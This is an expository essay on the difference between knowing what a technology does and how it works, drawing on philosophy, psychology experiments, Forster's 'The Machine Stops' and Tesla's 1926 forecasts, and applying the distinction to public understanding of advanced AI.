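# Knowing what a technology does and knowing how it works: what non-specialists need to understand, from the smartphone to advanced AI

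## What it means to understand a technology

A person can know what a machine does without knowing how it works. Most refrigerator owners know that the machine keeps milk cold and that the door should stay shut, but few could say what the compressor is for. Philosophers of technology, psychologists and teachers of computing study the gap between these two kinds of knowledge, which matters when people without technical training must use a device, decide whether to trust it or vote on rules for it. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has made the gap more important, because voters and politicians now have to judge systems that hardly any of them could explain.

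### Two descriptions of a smartphone

Trying to describe a smartphone to someone living in 1926 brings out the difference between knowing what it does and knowing how it works. Several writers have tried versions of this exercise. *Tim Wu suggests an experiment*, in The New Atlantis, discusses one by the legal scholar Tim Wu, in which a traveller from 1914 questions a smartphone user behind a curtain and so learns only what the device can do. In *whats is an iphone* (Talking Points Memo, 2024), the writer wonders how to explain the phone to a mother who died in 1981, and immediately thinks of its uses for photos and social media.

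One way to answer is to keep to what the phone does. Nearly all the words can then come from the listener's own world:

> It is a telephone that fits in a waistcoat pocket and needs no wire. Its owner can ring up almost anyone, in nearly any country, from the street or a moving train. It is also a camera that needs no film and shows the picture at once, in colour. It holds a map of the whole world and marks where the owner is standing. It delivers letters and photographs a second or two after the owner sends them. It also gives access to something like a library of newspapers, encyclopaedias, gramophone records and cinema films from many countries. The owner can tap out a question on the glass front and read an answer. It needs charging every night or so, like the accumulator of a wireless set. In remote country it may pick up no signal, and most of these services then stop.

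Another way is to tell the listener how the phone works, and here the familiar words soon run out:

A smartphone contains a silicon chip with billions of transistors. A transistor does the job of a valve in a wireless set, using a small voltage at one electrode to control the current between two others, but it has no hot filament, and about a thousand would fit side by side across a human hair. The phone uses transistors as switches and represents everything it handles, whether a number, a letter or a speck of colour, as a pattern of ons and offs. Groups of transistors store these patterns, compare them and add them. Software is a long list of instructions for these operations, which the phone also stores as patterns, and a new list makes the same chip do a different job. The phone exchanges patterns with other devices through a radio transmitter, which is deliberately weak. The telephone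 company divides the country into cells, each with its own mast, and the weak signals allow cells some distance apart to use the same wavelengths without disturbing one another. As the owner travels, one mast passes the connection to the next. Messages travel beyond the mast by packet switching, in which the phone cuts each message into short, addressed packets instead of holding a line open from end to end, as a call through a telephone exchange does. Machines along the way pass each packet on towards its address, not always by the same route, and the receiving device puts the packets back in order.

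Someone who had been told only what a smartphone is used for could pick one up and, after some fumbling, make a call. If they had instead been told only about transistors and packets, they would know a good deal about the device but might never guess that people use it to find their way home.

In 1926 the physicist Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for an amplifying device with three electrodes, made with copper sulphide, which closely resembled a later type of transistor. The Computer History Museum's *Who Invented the Transistor?* finds no evidence that he ever built a working one, and according to IEEE-USA InSight, good enough semiconductor materials were still decades away, so the radio industry could do nothing with the idea. A physicist of 1926 could therefore have followed an explanation of transistors without much trouble, but it would not have told him that a pocket telephone with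 a library in it was on the way.

### Function, mechanism and consequences

The description in familiar words gives *functional understanding*, which means knowing what a thing does, what it is for, and how it responds to its user and its conditions. The sentences about charging and remote country are part of this, as is the sentence about letters. The description with the transistors gives *mechanistic understanding*, or knowing the parts and processes that make a thing do what it does. In *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo and the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld illustrate the difference with an alarm clock, which beeps because a circuit between a power source and a buzzer closes, and also beeps to wake its owner. Both explanations are true, and neither can replace the other. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that a mechanistic explanation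 covers what the parts do and how they fit together in space and time, so even a complete list of a phone's components does not explain how the phone works.

*Knowledge of consequences* is knowing how a technology affects people and societies once it is widely used. Neither description of the smartphone includes any, so a listener in 1926 could have memorized both and still not foreseen that schools would argue over whether to ban phones, or that police would use phone records to reconstruct a suspect's movements. These effects depend on what the phone does, but also on prices, laws, habits and how many other people own one.

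What counts as mechanism depends on the *level of description*, meaning how finely one divides a system into parts. "The transmitter sends the message to the mast" describes mechanism to somebody who asks how a phone makes a call. To a radio engineer, it describes what the transmitter does, and the mechanism is in the oscillators and amplifiers. Those rely on transistors, which rely on the behaviour of electrons in silicon. Mechanism at one level is function at the next level down, so a person understands a phone's mechanism only down to some level.

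In psychology, a *mental model* is a person's picture of how a system works, which they use to predict its behaviour. The model can be wrong and still be useful. Someone who thinks every phone call goes up to a satellite is mistaken, but would still be right to step out of the cellar for a better signal. Psychologists also describe an *illusion of explanatory depth*, which is people's tendency to think they can explain how something works until they try. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld list helicopters and flush toilets among the devices that produce this illusion, and report the suggestion that people mistake their understanding of a device's function for an understanding of its mechanism.

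### Why there is no single test

Philosophers disagree about whether understanding is a kind of knowledge, an ability, or the possession of a mental model. *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences* also separates explanatory understanding, roughly a grasp of why something is so, from objectual understanding, a grasp of a whole subject or thing. Researchers in computing education have met the same difficulty in practice. *Bridging the Dual Nature* (2026) distinguishes comprehension, knowing that something is the case, from enabledness, knowing how to use and adapt a technical artefact. It also describes an account of how people read computer programs, in which beginners tend to get stuck in a program's structure and fail to connect it with the program's purpose. Unlike the refrigerator owner, they understand some of the mechanism but not the function.

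Governments and scientists regularly call for better public understanding of new technologies. In *Technological Understanding* (2025), Eline de Jong and Sebastian De Haro object that such calls stay vague, and may achieve little, until someone works out what that understanding would be. They propose to treat it as the ability to recognise how to achieve a practical aim by using an artefact. This requires the artefact to be intelligible to the person, and their criterion for intelligibility is that the person can recognise the characteristic consequences of operating the artefact without actually operating it.

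It follows that the standard varies with what the person is trying to do. In *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) the same two philosophers give the example of a taxi driver, who may understand the car well enough to drive it and be helpless when it breaks down, and of a shipyard owner who knows exactly what the vessels are capable of and could not sail one. They suggest testing people with what-if questions, and different questions for different roles. An operator should be able to say what happens if the conditions change, and a designer what happens if the inner structure changes. Somebody looking for new applications should be able to say whether the artefact would still be suitable if the aim changed. (They keep the name "functional understanding" for this last ability, a narrower sense than Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld's.)

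The method works for other tasks too. For a smartphone, the questions might be these:

| Task | A question that tests it |
|---|---|
| Operating | What happens to the call if I take the lift to the basement? |
| Repairing | The phone charges only when I hold the plug at an angle. Which part is at fault? |
| Improving | If we double the transmitter's power, what happens to the battery and to calls in other cells? |
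| Foreseeing failure | Which services will a town lose, and in what order, if the electricity is off for two days? |
| Judging danger | Can the radio waves harm me? Can a stranger read my messages? |
| Voting on rules | What would change if the law forbade companies to sell records of where phones have been? |

A person may do well on one line of this table and badly on the next. Repairing and improving a technology require some knowledge of its mechanism, but operating it mostly does not. De Jong and De Haro remark that one can send an email without knowing how a processor or the internet works. As a counterexample, they note that a crane driver has to know how the angle of the slings affects the weight the crane can safely lift, which is knowledge of forces inside the apparatus.

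They also set a strict standard for understanding. On their account, a motorist who knows that petrol will wreck a diesel engine, but not why, lacks understanding. This seems too demanding for the task of filling the tank, since the bare rule protects the engine just as well. He is worse off for not knowing why only when he meets something the rule does not cover, such as an unfamiliar fuel.

### How much mechanism people need

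If understanding a technology required knowing its mechanism at every level, nobody would understand a smartphone. The programmer who writes a messaging service probably could not explain how electrons behave in silicon, and the physicist who can explain it may be unable to write the service. The extreme view that people must be able to explain how a thing works before they can understand or judge it therefore leaves open how much of the mechanism they must explain.

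People who are not engineers sometimes need to know how a machine works, even though it affects them through what it does, which anyone can observe. Those observations are a reliable guide only while conditions stay the same. A crane driver who has only ever seen lifts with the slings close to vertical has observed nothing that would warn him of the danger when somebody spreads them wide.

A third view, between these two, is that the answer depends on the task. De Jong and De Haro argue that people often do not need to know a technology's inner workings to debate what it may do to society. They need to know its capabilities and be able to imagine what others might use it for, which takes more than a list of facts. De Jong and De Haro acknowledge that people who do not know the underlying mechanics may overlook risks or limitations that only become apparent at a deeper technical level. They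 reply that analyses by people with technical understanding should ideally accompany the debate, and that not everyone can acquire such understanding anyway. But this still requires somebody to know the mechanism, and everyone else needs some reason to believe what that person tells them.

The argument has two further limits. First, it is conceptual, with no experiment behind it, and "it depends on the task" is not very informative until somebody has measured how well people do particular tasks with and without knowledge of the mechanism. Second, de Jong and De Haro developed their account for physical artefacts. They expect it to extend to software, but say this needs more theoretical work.

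### The terms for AI

A *large language model* is an AI system that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and then train further to make it useful. Today's chatbots are built on these models. Ordinary software follows rules that programmers write, such as a rule that a smartphone's alarm should ring at the set time. Language models instead learn their behaviour from examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of this process.

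Developers first collect text, much of it from the internet, and clean it by removing duplicates and some of the harmful material. They then train the model on this text, a stage called pre-training. The model is a network of simple processing units in layers, and each connection between units has a numerical strength called a weight. Given the beginning of a passage, the network assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly so that the piece that actually came next would have received a higher probability. It repeats this step over an enormous body of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant.

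In post-training, developers refine the base model. They may train it further on examples chosen for a particular purpose. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward may be based on people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check that the answer is correct. Developers then build the model into a product with a chat window, filters and perhaps web access. If they also give it tools and let it pursue goals with little supervision, the result is an *AI agent*.

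People write the layout of an AI model's network and the training procedure, and the procedure sets the weights. A developer can explain how the layers and weights work but still be unable to say why the model gave one answer and not another. The engineers who built a smartphone's radio and wrote its software could together have explained in detail how the phone works, which is one reason to be careful in comparing the two technologies.

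Two lines of work on finished AI models correspond to the two kinds of understanding. An *evaluation* tests what an AI system does on set tasks, without looking inside it. For example, developers might give a model a thousand programming problems and count the correct solutions. *Interpretability research* examines a trained system's internal workings to try to find out how they produce its behaviour.

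*AI risk* means the possibility of serious harm from advanced AI systems, including systems that people fail to control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts these harms into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes cyberattacks and help with making biological weapons. Malfunctions range from false information to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks arise from widespread use and include damage to employment and to people's ability to make their own choices.

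These groups do not all require the same knowledge. Anyone who knows that a system can find weaknesses in software can see why criminals might want it. Forecasts about employment require knowledge of consequences, and economists who have that knowledge still disagree about the size of the effect. The case for knowing the mechanism is strongest for loss of control, where the problem, as with the crane driver, is predicting how a system will behave in circumstances that nobody has tried.

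## Theories of functional and mechanistic understanding

### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached this subject by asking how people predict what a system will do next. *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three strategies for doing this. Dennett called them stances because they belong to the person making the prediction, who can take any of them towards the same object.

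Someone who takes the *physical stance* predicts what an object will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* gives the example of a rock sliding down a slope, whose motion can be predicted precisely from knowledge of gravity and friction. The physical stance works for everything in principle, but in practice the calculation is often too large. Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance* notes that one could predict a chess computer's moves from the physical state of the machine, but that doing so would be an enormous task.

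The *design stance* avoids most of this work. Someone who takes it ignores what an object is made of and assumes it will do what it was designed to do. In Dennett's example, a person who recognises an unfamiliar object as an alarm clock can conclude, without any physics, that pressing a few buttons will make it ring some hours later. People take this stance towards nearly every machine they use, but it fails when the machine is not in working order. "Strike the match and it will light" is a prediction from the design stance, and *Intentional systems* (Coyne, 2023) mentions wet matches as a case where such predictions fail. Explaining why the match stays unlit requires returning to the physical stance and thinking about damp chemicals. Dennett observed that people mostly keep the physical stance for such breakdowns, as when somebody points out that the computer is not plugged in.

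Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and goals, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those goals. Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design, and that a human opponent would do better to look for the best move and expect the machine to make it. This method assumes that the program is rationally designed as well as free of malfunction, as Dennett explains in a passage reproduced by Stich (2011) in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*. The stance therefore fails when a program has a blind spot. If a program always captures an undefended pawn, even when the pawn is bait, an opponent who expects good moves will mispredict it, and one who has heard about the flaw will win. Dennett added that the stance's success is a practical matter, which leaves open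 whether the computer really has beliefs.

To take the design stance towards a device, one needs to know what it is for. Mechanistic understanding corresponds poorly to the physical stance, because it can also rely on the design stance, applied to the device's parts. A mechanic who reasons that a flat battery cannot turn the starter motor is doing very little physics. She is assuming that the starter motor would do its job if it had current. Dennett allowed for this when he noted that one can predict a chess computer from its design by treating its smallest working elements as routines that generate strategies, as circuits that multiply, or as transistors.

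### One kind of understanding or two

Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld ask whether the design and physical stances produce two kinds of understanding or one kind directed at two different things. They firmly defend the view that functions and mechanisms are importantly different things to understand, but only tentatively offer the stronger claim that the understanding itself differs in kind.

Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld argue that both functional and mechanistic explanations are about causes. A functional explanation might say that a fawn has white spots to hide it from predators. The hiding comes after the fawn's spots, so it can't have caused them. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld take the explanation as shorthand for a history in which spots hid earlier fawns, which survived to have spotted young. People appear to understand functional explanations this way. In an experiment by Lombrozo and the psychologist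 Susan Carey, people accepted a functional explanation of a feature only if they also agreed that the thing probably wouldn't have the feature if the feature hadn't produced the effect cited.

The two explanations differ in how much of the causal process they specify. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld use William James's comparison of Romeo with iron filings near a magnet. If a wall is in the way, the filings press against it, but Romeo climbs over or finds some other route to Juliet. Somebody who knows what Romeo wants can predict where he will end up without knowing how he will get there. Similarly, "it wakes its owner" is true of alarm clocks with very different mechanisms.

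They give two arguments for the bolder answer. One is that functional understanding includes a standard of success, which a causal process by itself lacks. Somebody who knows what an alarm clock is for can judge whether it has done its job well, usually from the user's or the designer's point of view. The judgment depends on the point of view, as a fawn's camouflage is good for the fawn and bad for the mountain lion. The other argument is that people can be content with a functional explanation and never learn whether the clock is electronic or pneumatic. They only need to accept that some mechanism could do the job, whereas a mechanistic explanation has to describe the one actually inside.

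Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld themselves raise the strongest objection, which is that showing that functions and mechanisms differ, or even that people reason differently about them, does not show that there are two kinds of understanding. Statistics supports inductive inferences and geometry supports deductive ones, but hardly anyone would conclude that a person who has studied both has two kinds of knowledge. The argument from the clock's insides is also weaker than it seems, because mechanistic explanations leave lower-level details open too. Someone who explains the beep by saying that a circuit closed may not know whether a metal contact or a transistor closed it.

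The modest answer, that functions and mechanisms are different things to know, is enough for practical purposes. If it is right, a person can know one without the other, and it makes sense to ask which tasks they do worse as a result.

### Mechanisms inside mechanisms

In a 1975 paper, the philosopher Robert Cummins gave the standard account of how function and mechanism connect, which he called functional analysis. It explains an ability of a whole system by dividing it into simpler abilities of the parts and showing how the parts work together. A refrigerator, for example, keeps milk cold. Its compressor squeezes a vapour, making it hot. The condenser, usually at the back, lets the heat escape into the kitchen, and the vapour turns to liquid. A narrow valve then lowers the liquid's pressure, so that it becomes very cold, and it boils in the evaporator, taking heat from the food compartment.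 None of these parts could keep milk cold alone, but connected in a loop they can. One can then explain how the compressor squeezes vapour by describing its motor, piston and valves. The analysis stops at what physics explains directly, such as why a gas warms when compressed.

On this account, a part's function is what it contributes to the ability one is trying to explain, so the function depends on the question. The condenser in a refrigerator gets rid of unwanted heat, but in a heat pump that runs the same cycle to warm a house, the condenser's function is to supply heat.

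Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, has been stricter about what counts as a mechanism. He holds that a mechanistic explanation must identify a system's real components and describe what they do and how they are organised. A diagram of boxes, each with a simple task, might reproduce the system's behaviour perfectly without corresponding to anything inside it. Craver also treats levels as local. A refrigerator's compressor is one level below the refrigerator because it is a working part of it, but the question of whether the compressor is on the same level as a transistor in a phone has no answer.

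In both refrigerators and smartphones, the distinction between function and mechanism is relative to a level, and how far down a person's knowledge needs to go depends on the problem. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a request for a mechanism as a request to fill in at least some of the details between cause and effect. If a refrigerator cools poorly because dust covers the condenser, the owner needs to know that the condenser sheds heat, but doesn't need to know about pistons. An engineer who wants to replace the refrigerant with a less harmful gas has to know how gases behave under pressure. Once the object and level are specified, what the whole does and what the parts do are still separate facts, and a person can learn either without the other.

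### What knowledge of a mechanism adds

Symbols make the difference easier to see. A device's behaviour is a function *f(x, c)*, where *x* is the input (whatever the user does to the device or puts into it) and *c* is the conditions in which it operates.

At its simplest, functional knowledge is a record of what a device did in particular cases, usually with a rule of thumb that fits them all. Practical instructions also belong in this category. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that describing how to drive a car is very different from describing how its internal mechanisms work, and a driving lesson is largely about which inputs produce which results. But infinitely many rules fit every recorded case and give different results in other cases. Someone who knows the mechanism knows what the parts do and how they combine, and can use this to work out what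 the device will do in a case nobody has tried.

Take an electric kettle. The input *x* is the amount of water in litres, and the conditions *c* are the water's starting temperature *T*, in degrees Celsius, and the mains voltage *V*. The heating element is a resistor, so its power is *V*²/*R*, where *R* is its resistance. A litre of water needs about 4,200 joules for each degree of warming. If one ignores the heat that escapes, the time to boil in seconds is

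*f(x, c)* = 4,200 × *x* × (100 − *T*) ÷ (*V*²/*R*)

A British kettle might have a resistance of 26.5 ohms, which at 230 volts gives a power of about 2,000 watts. At that power, a litre of water at 20 degrees boils in 168 seconds, just under three minutes. The kettle's owner knows the boiling time from experience, without any formula, and knows that half a litre takes half as long.

Suppose she takes the kettle to the United States and uses it with a plug adapter at 120 volts. Her experience doesn't help, because she has only used the kettle at 230 volts and may never have noticed that voltage matters. The power depends on the square of the voltage, so it falls to about 540 watts, and the water takes over ten minutes to boil. That is longer than the rough doubling in time she might reasonably expect from roughly half the voltage.

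The same reasoning applies to faults. A broken part turns *f* into a different function, but the owner has only observed the old one. Suppose the kettle boils but doesn't switch itself off. In many kettles, steam heats a metal strip, which bends and trips the switch. Someone who knows this will check whether an open lid is letting the steam escape and, if not, will suspect the strip. They have no reason to suspect the heating element, because the water still boils.

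Redesign means choosing a new *f* and working back to the parts. To boil a litre in three minutes at 120 volts, the kettle would need an element of about 7 ohms. That element would draw about 17 amps, more than an ordinary 15-amp American circuit should carry. A designer who knew only what kettles do would not foresee that this one would trip the circuit breaker.

The kettle also shows the limits of knowing a mechanism. Knowing that the metal of the element resists the current because vibrating atoms scatter moving electrons does not help anyone predict the boiling time. A false belief about the mechanism can be worse than none. Somebody who thinks that a heater's power is proportional to the voltage will calculate that the water boils in five and a half minutes, and may trust this wrong answer more than a guess because they calculated it. A traveller who has tried a British kettle in an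 American hotel knows the right answer without any theory. Trying something can replace knowledge of the mechanism when the trial is easy and safe, but with the crane and its slings the trial is dangerous.

Dennett also saw, with chess computers, that a complete description of the parts helps with prediction only if someone can work through it in time. The developer of a language model can print out every weight, but in general the way to get from the weights to the model's answer is to run the model, which means observing the answer rather than predicting it.

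The formula makes functional knowledge look more limited than it is, since nobody limits their expectations to cases they have seen. The person who recognised an alarm clock had never seen that particular clock, and relied on what people generally know about alarm clocks. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how much real users gain from an account of the mechanism. Psychologists have tested this by teaching people to operate an unfamiliar control panel, with or without explaining how it worked. Other experiments have examined how people extend what they know to new cases.

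### How explanations guide generalisation

Lombrozo and Gwynne (2014), in *Explanation and inference*, invented plants, animals and artefacts so that participants would have no prior knowledge of them. Participants learned, for example, that a gene called XP2 causes the speckled pattern of a plant called a narp, and that the pattern attracts butterflies, which help with pollination. They then explained in a sentence why narps have a speckled pattern. The question's wording allowed them to mention the gene, the butterflies or both.

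Next, participants read about two more speckled plants. Tomas have the same gene as narps, but their speckles serve as camouflage. Laks have a different gene, and their speckles attract butterflies. Participants answered three questions about each plant on a nine-point scale, such as how likely a toma's pattern is to be very dense if a narp's is.

Of the 252 people in the experiment, 193 gave a functional explanation, 91 gave a mechanistic one, and some gave both. Those who gave a functional explanation rated the item with the shared function about 0.9 points higher than those who did not. The corresponding difference for mechanisms was only 0.3 points and could easily have been chance. Everyone had read the same facts, so knowing more about functions cannot explain the result.

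People who already cared about functions may have both explained and generalised in that way. Lombrozo and Gwynne therefore ran a second experiment, with 484 people, in which they supplied the explanation. After the same facts about narps, one group read that the gene was the reason for the speckles, and the other read that the butterflies were. Ratings for items with a shared function averaged 6.07 after functional explanations and 5.69 after mechanistic ones. Ratings for items with a shared mechanism hardly differed. The effect was small, and Lombrozo and Gwynne excluded another 224 participants, mostly because of blank answers.

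The participants then explained the features of new items in their own words. They tended to use the sort of explanation they had just read, even when they moved from organisms to artefacts or the other way round. People who relied more on shared functions did not rely less on shared mechanisms in either experiment, so one way of thinking does not seem to exclude the other.

These results support the idea that the distinction is psychologically real, at least for functions. They do not show that either kind of explanation leads to better predictions, because narps do not exist and so no answer about tomas or laks was right or wrong.

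Later work suggests a way functional reasoning can mislead. *Structure-function fit underlies the evaluation of teleological explanations*, by Liquin and Lombrozo, reports five studies with 852 participants. People given information about a function paid less attention to the mechanism when they judged an explanation, and seemed to go by how well the feature suited the supposed purpose. This shortcut is often sensible, since wings suit flying for good evolutionary reasons. But earthworms' tunnels also suit aerating soil, even though earthworms dig them to find food and avoid the sun.

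### Whether to explain function first

If function and mechanism are separate things to learn, a teacher has to choose which to teach first. In *A Right Way to Explain?*, McCarthy and Keil (2022) asked 160 American adults whether a teacher explaining a machine or a part of an animal or plant should begin with what it is for or how it works. Participants clearly favoured beginning with function, whether they saw the explanations or only heard what each would cover. Another 320 adults each read or considered a single explanation and rated the order of its contents from 1 to 100. They gave significantly higher ratings when function came first (regression coefficient of about 18).

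McCarthy and Keil suspected that the preference had more to do with levels than with function. Explaining what a thing is for involves describing the whole, while explaining how it works involves describing its parts. In two further studies, with 80 people each, they removed all mention of function and mechanism and asked only about wholes, parts and parts of parts. People wanted the whole before the part, and the part before its own parts.

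McCarthy and Keil then tested the two preferences against each other. Eighty people choosing between the mechanism of the whole and the function of one part showed no preference. McCarthy and Keil suggest that the choice may make little sense, because explaining how the whole works largely consists of explaining what the parts do, as Cummins's analysis would lead one to expect. Another 80 people, choosing between the mechanism of the whole and the function of a part of a part, put the mechanism first, abandoning the rule about function to keep working downwards.

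People may strongly prefer one order without learning better from it. In *Strong but wrong*, McCarthy, Courtney and Keil (2024) tested this with 96 adults and four items: a laser welder, a power steering system, a fish's swim bladder and a firefly's light organ. Some participants read about function and then mechanism, some read the same material in the opposite order, and some had no lesson. All then answered three multiple-choice questions about function and three about mechanism. Guessing would average 0.75 correct out of three.

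| Group | Function questions correct (of 3) | Mechanism questions correct (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Had a lesson, in either order | 2.83 | 2.16 |
| Had no lesson | 1.06 | 1.09 |

The lessons worked, but their order made no significant difference. People who read about the mechanism first did slightly better on the mechanism questions, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. An earlier study by the same research group had also found no benefit from putting function first. The newer study is not conclusive on its own, because it had only about thirty people in each group, enough to detect a medium-sized effect but not a small one. People who had a lesson also got nearly all the function questions right, which left little room for a better order to raise their scores.

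The scores do confirm the common belief that mechanism is harder to learn. *Crowd-counting technology within the Smart City context*, a study of explanations for the public, similarly found that people understood crowd-counting systems better after a functional explanation than after a mechanistic one, both in their own estimation and on an objective measure. A teacher with only a few minutes may therefore do well to spend them on function, regardless of which should be taught first.

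McCarthy and colleagues also gave 80 adults only half of the material. Those who read only about function averaged 1.97 on the mechanism questions, and those who read only about mechanism averaged 2.13 on the function questions, so both groups could work out much of what they had not read. However, the pictures in the lessons may have revealed some of it, and adults already know enough about machines and animals to make informed guesses.

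The two lessons had less equal effects on children, who know less than adults. McCarthy, Courtney and Keil (2024), in *Children's unexpected inferences across knowledge types*, asked 125 children aged six to nine simpler questions about the same items. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would give 1.5 out of three. Children who had learned only the mechanism did as well on the function questions as those who had learned the function. But children who had learned only the function averaged 1.69 on the mechanism questions, compared with 2.33 for those who had learned the mechanism. The eight- and nine-year-olds in the function group did a little better than guessing on the mechanism questions, but the six- and seven-year-olds did not.

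One of the mechanism questions was whether a fish goes deeper or higher when its swim bladder gets bigger. This is a question about *f(x, c)* for a case that a lesson on function doesn't cover. Knowing that the bladder helps the fish stay still in the water isn't enough to answer it, because the bladder could do that in several ways. A child who knows that the bladder holds gas, and that gas makes things float, can work out the answer.

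## Explaining a smartphone a century ago, and explaining advanced AI now

The imaginary listener of 1926 could grasp what a smartphone does much more easily than how it works. Some writers on AI conclude from stories like this that the public can understand a future system in the same way, while others use very similar stories to argue that nobody could. Before applying the story to AI, we should check it against what people of the time wrote about the machines they used and the ones they expected.

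### Trams, money and the Machine

In *Science as a Vocation*, a 1917 lecture published in 1919, the sociologist Max Weber remarked that a tram passenger who is not a physicist has no idea what sets the tram in motion. Weber added that the passenger does not need to know, because he can count on the tram to behave as usual and plan his journey around it. Weber thought that people who live without such machines know far more about their own tools.

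He also used the example of money. He bet that even the economists in the hall would nearly all disagree about why money buys things, and why it sometimes buys more and sometimes less. They could all still pay for lunch, but what they had learned by using money depended on conditions that soon changed. By November 1923, a loaf of bread in Berlin cost about 200 billion marks, and experience of ordinary prices was no guide.

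According to Weber, modern people who don't know how a technology works know or believe that they could find out whenever they wished. This was true of the tram, because an engineer could have explained the motor. But someone can believe that an explanation is available when it isn't, and may not discover the mistake until the machine breaks down.

In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground, each in a single room, and a worldwide Machine supplies their food, air, music and conversation. A lecturer called Vashti is sure that she knows all about the transport system, but she knows only that she would summon a car, which would take her down a tunnel to a lift, which would take her to an air-ship. She mistakes knowing how to use the system for understanding how it works, an error that psychologists named the illusion of explanatory depth about ninety years later.

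Her son Kuno, by contrast, reasons that the workmen who built the city must have had ventilation shafts, because people still breathed the air outside at the time. He searches the railway tunnels until he finds one, and climbs out by a route that the official handbook says does not exist. When the Machine later fails, Vashti presses the button for her door, sees it open, and wrongly concludes that somebody has mended the Machine. She does not know that the door works by a simple hinge of its own, with no connection to the central power station.

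By the end of E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", nobody can repair the Machine. The original engineers left full directions, and each of their successors mastered a portion of them, but no one alive understands the whole. The authorities ask the inhabitants of Sumatra to familiarise themselves with the workings of the power station, which is in France. The story is fiction, so it is evidence of what a writer could see in 1909, not of how people really behave. But it works well as a thought experiment for separating two tasks, because Vashti, the main character, knows enough to live in the Machine but nothing that would help her foresee or diagnose its failure.

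### What Forster and Tesla foresaw

Forster was right about a surprising number of functions. Vashti holds a round plate that, after about fifteen seconds, shows her son on the other side of the world, and he can see her too. She turns a knob to stop other people from calling, and three minutes later faces a backlog of messages. She lectures for ten minutes from her armchair to listeners who are also at home. The story also has a machine that writes poetry, which starts to produce bad rhymes.

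In January 1926 the inventor Nikola Tesla predicted something like a smartphone. In *When Woman is Boss*, the journalist John B. Kennedy (1926) reported for Collier's magazine that Tesla expected people to see and hear one another across thousands of miles as if face to face, using an instrument small enough for a waistcoat pocket. The quotation circulates widely online, and Snopes' *Did Nikola Tesla Describe Cell Phones in 1926?* (2021) confirms that it is genuine. A newspaper report of the interview, *No Limit to Radio Sway* (1926), compared the device to the magic crystal in fairy tales. Readers who knew nothing about radio could understand the comparison at once, because for centuries people had told stories about seeing things far away.

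The people who share the quotation usually leave out the rest of the interview, which covers a great deal more:

| Tesla's forecast in 1926 | Kind | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A pocket instrument for seeing and hearing distant people and events | Function | Came true |
| Pilotless aircraft guided by radio | Function | Came true |
| A daily newspaper that a wireless machine prints at home overnight | Function | Half right: the news arrives by wireless, mostly on a screen |
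| The pocket instrument will be much simpler than a telephone of 1926 | Mechanism | Wrong |
| Aircraft will carry no fuel and receive their power by wireless | Mechanism | Wrong |
| Closer contact will harmonise the interests of nations | Consequences | Wrong, at least so far |
| Women will become as well educated as men, and then better educated | Consequences (of social change, not of wireless) | Came true in many countries |
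| Marriage and motherhood may become abhorrent, and society more like a beehive | Consequences (of the same change) | Wrong |

Tesla was least accurate about how the technology would work. A smartphone may be simple to use, but with its billions of transistors it is among the most complicated objects people have made. His mistake about wireless power also made him wrong about some of what technology would do. He predicted aircraft that would never need fuel, but they depended on receiving power wirelessly, which has not become practical. His prediction of a pocket instrument was safer because he said little about how it would work, so engineers could fulfil it with transistors and packet switching, which he had not described.

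Forster and Tesla imagined devices with nearly the same function but drew opposite conclusions from them, which is further evidence that function is easier to foresee than consequences. Kennedy quotes Tesla as blaming most of humanity's troubles on the size of the earth, which keeps people and nations apart. Tesla therefore expected instant communication to bring understanding. Forster expected people who could talk to anyone to stop touching one another, and to stop travelling because everywhere had become alike. Neither forecast has come true. War broke out again in Europe thirteen years after Tesla's interview, and people who have video calls still travel in large numbers. Forster was more perceptive in one small matter. In his story, the Machine transmits faces without the nuances of expression, and people accept the result as good enough.

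Two texts are very little evidence, and they are not a fair sample because readers remember them for the parts that came true. A proper test would need forecasts that nobody had picked for their success. Both men also missed most of what a smartphone does. Neither described a pocket device that takes photographs, finds its owner's position on a map, or can do new jobs when somebody writes new software for it. They foresaw functions that people already wanted and that existing inventions made plausible. In 1909 telegraph cables lay on the sea bed, and four days before Collier's published the interview, John Logie Baird demonstrated television in London.

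People of the time could therefore foresee only some functions, though they could have understood many others if somebody had described them. The smartphone story sounds so encouraging because it concerns only their ability to understand a description.

### Two opposite lessons for AI

Some writers on AI risk use this kind of comparison to argue that non-specialists can understand what a powerful AI might do without knowing how it would work. They avoid the vague word "intelligence" and instead name particular abilities, such as finding patterns, predicting the results of an action, and planning steps towards a goal. People use these abilities every day, so they can imagine a machine that is better at them.

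Chess provides a precedent. In the 1830s Edgar Allan Poe argued that no pure machine could play the game. In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon explained how a computer could do it. The computer would examine its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on, then choose the move with the best outcome it could guarantee. With unlimited computing power it would play perfectly, but a real machine would have to stop after a few moves and estimate who was ahead. A reader of Shannon could therefore picture a machine that beat every human player, nearly half a century before one defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

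But chess has fixed rules and a clear definition of winning. "It plans better than any person" is much less definite, because a listener can't tell from it what better planning would achieve against obstacles such as a shortage of materials or other people's refusal to cooperate. A listener in 1926 who was told only that a smartphone "communicates better than any telegraph" would have had a similar problem.

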